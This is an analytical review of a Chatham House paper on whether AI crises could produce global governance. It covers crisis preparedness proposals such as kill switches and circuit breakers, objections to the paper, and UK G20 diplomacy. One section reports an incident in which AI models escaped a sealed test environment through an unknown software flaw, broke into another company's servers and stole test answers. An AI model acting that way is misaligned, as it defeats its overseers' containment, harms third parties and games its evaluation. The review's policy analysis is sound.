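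The Kigali Amendment shows that a ready draft saves time, but it changed a treaty that already worked, the Montreal Protocol, and no sudden disaster prompted it. AI has no such treaty to amend. States would also have to agree on the core of an AI treaty while they were still deadlocked. The authors reply that drafting commits nobody, and that states can postpone disputes over enforcement and sovereignty until they are ready to bring the treaty into force. That makes a draft easier to write, but China will not accept inspections, among other things, so states would still face the hardest argument in the middle of an emergency.

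The authors also want AI safety institutes to have formal roles in a crisis as well as research duties. The institutes' international network could host rapid-response teams like those countries use for cyberattacks and disease outbreaks. Governments would define in advance what counts as an AI emergency and what powers it triggers, such as demanding data from companies or temporarily restricting a system.

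Developers would build in two kinds of safeguard. A "circuit breaker" interrupts a model when it starts to produce something dangerous, such as the missing step in a chemical attack, while a "kill switch" shuts down or pauses the whole system. A kill switch works best when the developer runs the model on its own servers, and is much less effective once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes a Chinese model, due for open release, that could compete with the leading American ones.

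The remaining proposals are mostly about communication. Rival governments would set up back-channels like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. Companies would establish emergency contacts with governments and share information on failures, anonymised if necessary to protect trade secrets. Allied governments would investigate incidents together so they could jointly name a cause. Officials would rehearse in simulated crises. Middle powers could offer neutral places to negotiate and use their swing votes in international bodies. The authors also recommend helping poorer countries prepare, so that others do not again write the rules without them.

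### Objections and the authors' replies

Three chosen cases cannot show how often crises produce good rules. That would require counting the results of many crises, including forgotten ones after which nothing changed. The authors also draw their conditions for success from the same cases the conditions are meant to explain, and with so few cases, other explanations would fit equally well. They acknowledge that crises have not reliably produced good governance, and they give climate change as another problem where commitments have fallen short.

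An AI crisis may also fail to meet their conditions. The financial crisis hurt both the US and its competitors, but an AI failure could easily hurt only one of them. If a Chinese model helped criminals shut down American hospitals, the US might respond with sanctions instead of a treaty. Blame would be harder to establish than it was for WannaCry, since the relevant records might belong to a company with strong reasons to keep them private. Wilkinson and colleagues propose joint investigations for this reason, but concede that some audiences will almost always reject the findings. An investigation run by allies might not persuade China.

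Emergency powers carry their own dangers. *Navigating the AI Policy Crisis* (2026), which summarises a July workshop and does not claim to represent a consensus, includes a warning that crisis conditions can weaken accountability and lead to worse decisions. The authors would require judicial limits, outside scrutiny and transparency. These safeguards are sensible, but a government will be under the most pressure to ignore them when it is using the powers. The authors also decline to define good AI governance. They list the attacks of 11 September 2001 among the crises that changed international governance. Governments acted quickly and together after those attacks, including on financial monitoring and security cooperation, but not everyone liked the results.

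Some people oppose waiting for a crisis. According to The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*, the British politician Yvette Cooper wrote in a July 2026 essay for Chatham House that countries agreed on nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima, and that the world must not repeat this with AI. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book on Google DeepMind, also calls for regulation as soon as possible.

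The March paper would also prefer rules before a disaster. It calls its approach "explicitly second-best" and says that a crisis is neither desirable nor inevitable. It disagrees with Cooper about what is politically possible. Diplomats who believe the paper may try less hard to reach an early agreement, but most of its advice would be useful anyway. A well-funded safety institute and a working hotline could help to contain an incident even if no treaty followed.

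### Events since publication

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident resembling the loss of control the authors had described. During an internal test, its models found an unknown flaw in another company's software, escaped their sealed environment and reached a machine with an internet connection. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, and stole the answers to the test. Chatham House reported that a few cynics accused OpenAI of exaggerating to advertise its technology, and that neither company had given much detail. The US had recently introduced approval periods for new models, but these were voluntary and would not have helped, because the models escaped from a private research environment before any audit was due.

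The incident fits the first half of the thesis, since it brought no binding global rules. On 1 September Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that Washington would press other G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Ahmed (2026), in *Going rogue*, disputed the framing of the incident, asking whether it was time to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people. The description matters because calling an AI "rogue" makes it sound like a threat to everyone rather than a faulty product for its manufacturer to deal with.

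The incident is weak evidence on whether a major crisis could break the deadlock, because it did too little harm to test that claim. A weakness in the argument is that the authors do not say how bad an event must be to count as a crisis, so anyone can explain away an incident that changes nothing as too small.

Britain is now trying to broker a global AI agreement, which the authors thought nearly impossible. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham said in September he would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to do so. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes his proposed Manchester Compact, which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is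 putting the agreement ahead of its own AI legislation, so it could have neither if the talks fail.

In his December comment on the G20 presidency, Krasodomski is more hopeful about acting before a crisis than he and his co-authors were in their March paper. But his condition that the US and China must take part is the same obstacle described in that paper. He wrote the comment alone, so it is not evidence that Isabella Wilkinson has changed her mind.

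The compact could still be useful preparation even if it falls short of binding rules. Governments turned to the G20 in 2008, and in another emergency it would be easier to strengthen a reporting system that members had already tried than to invent one. If the US and China accepted binding limits in 2027 without a disaster, that would be strong evidence against the March paper's thesis.
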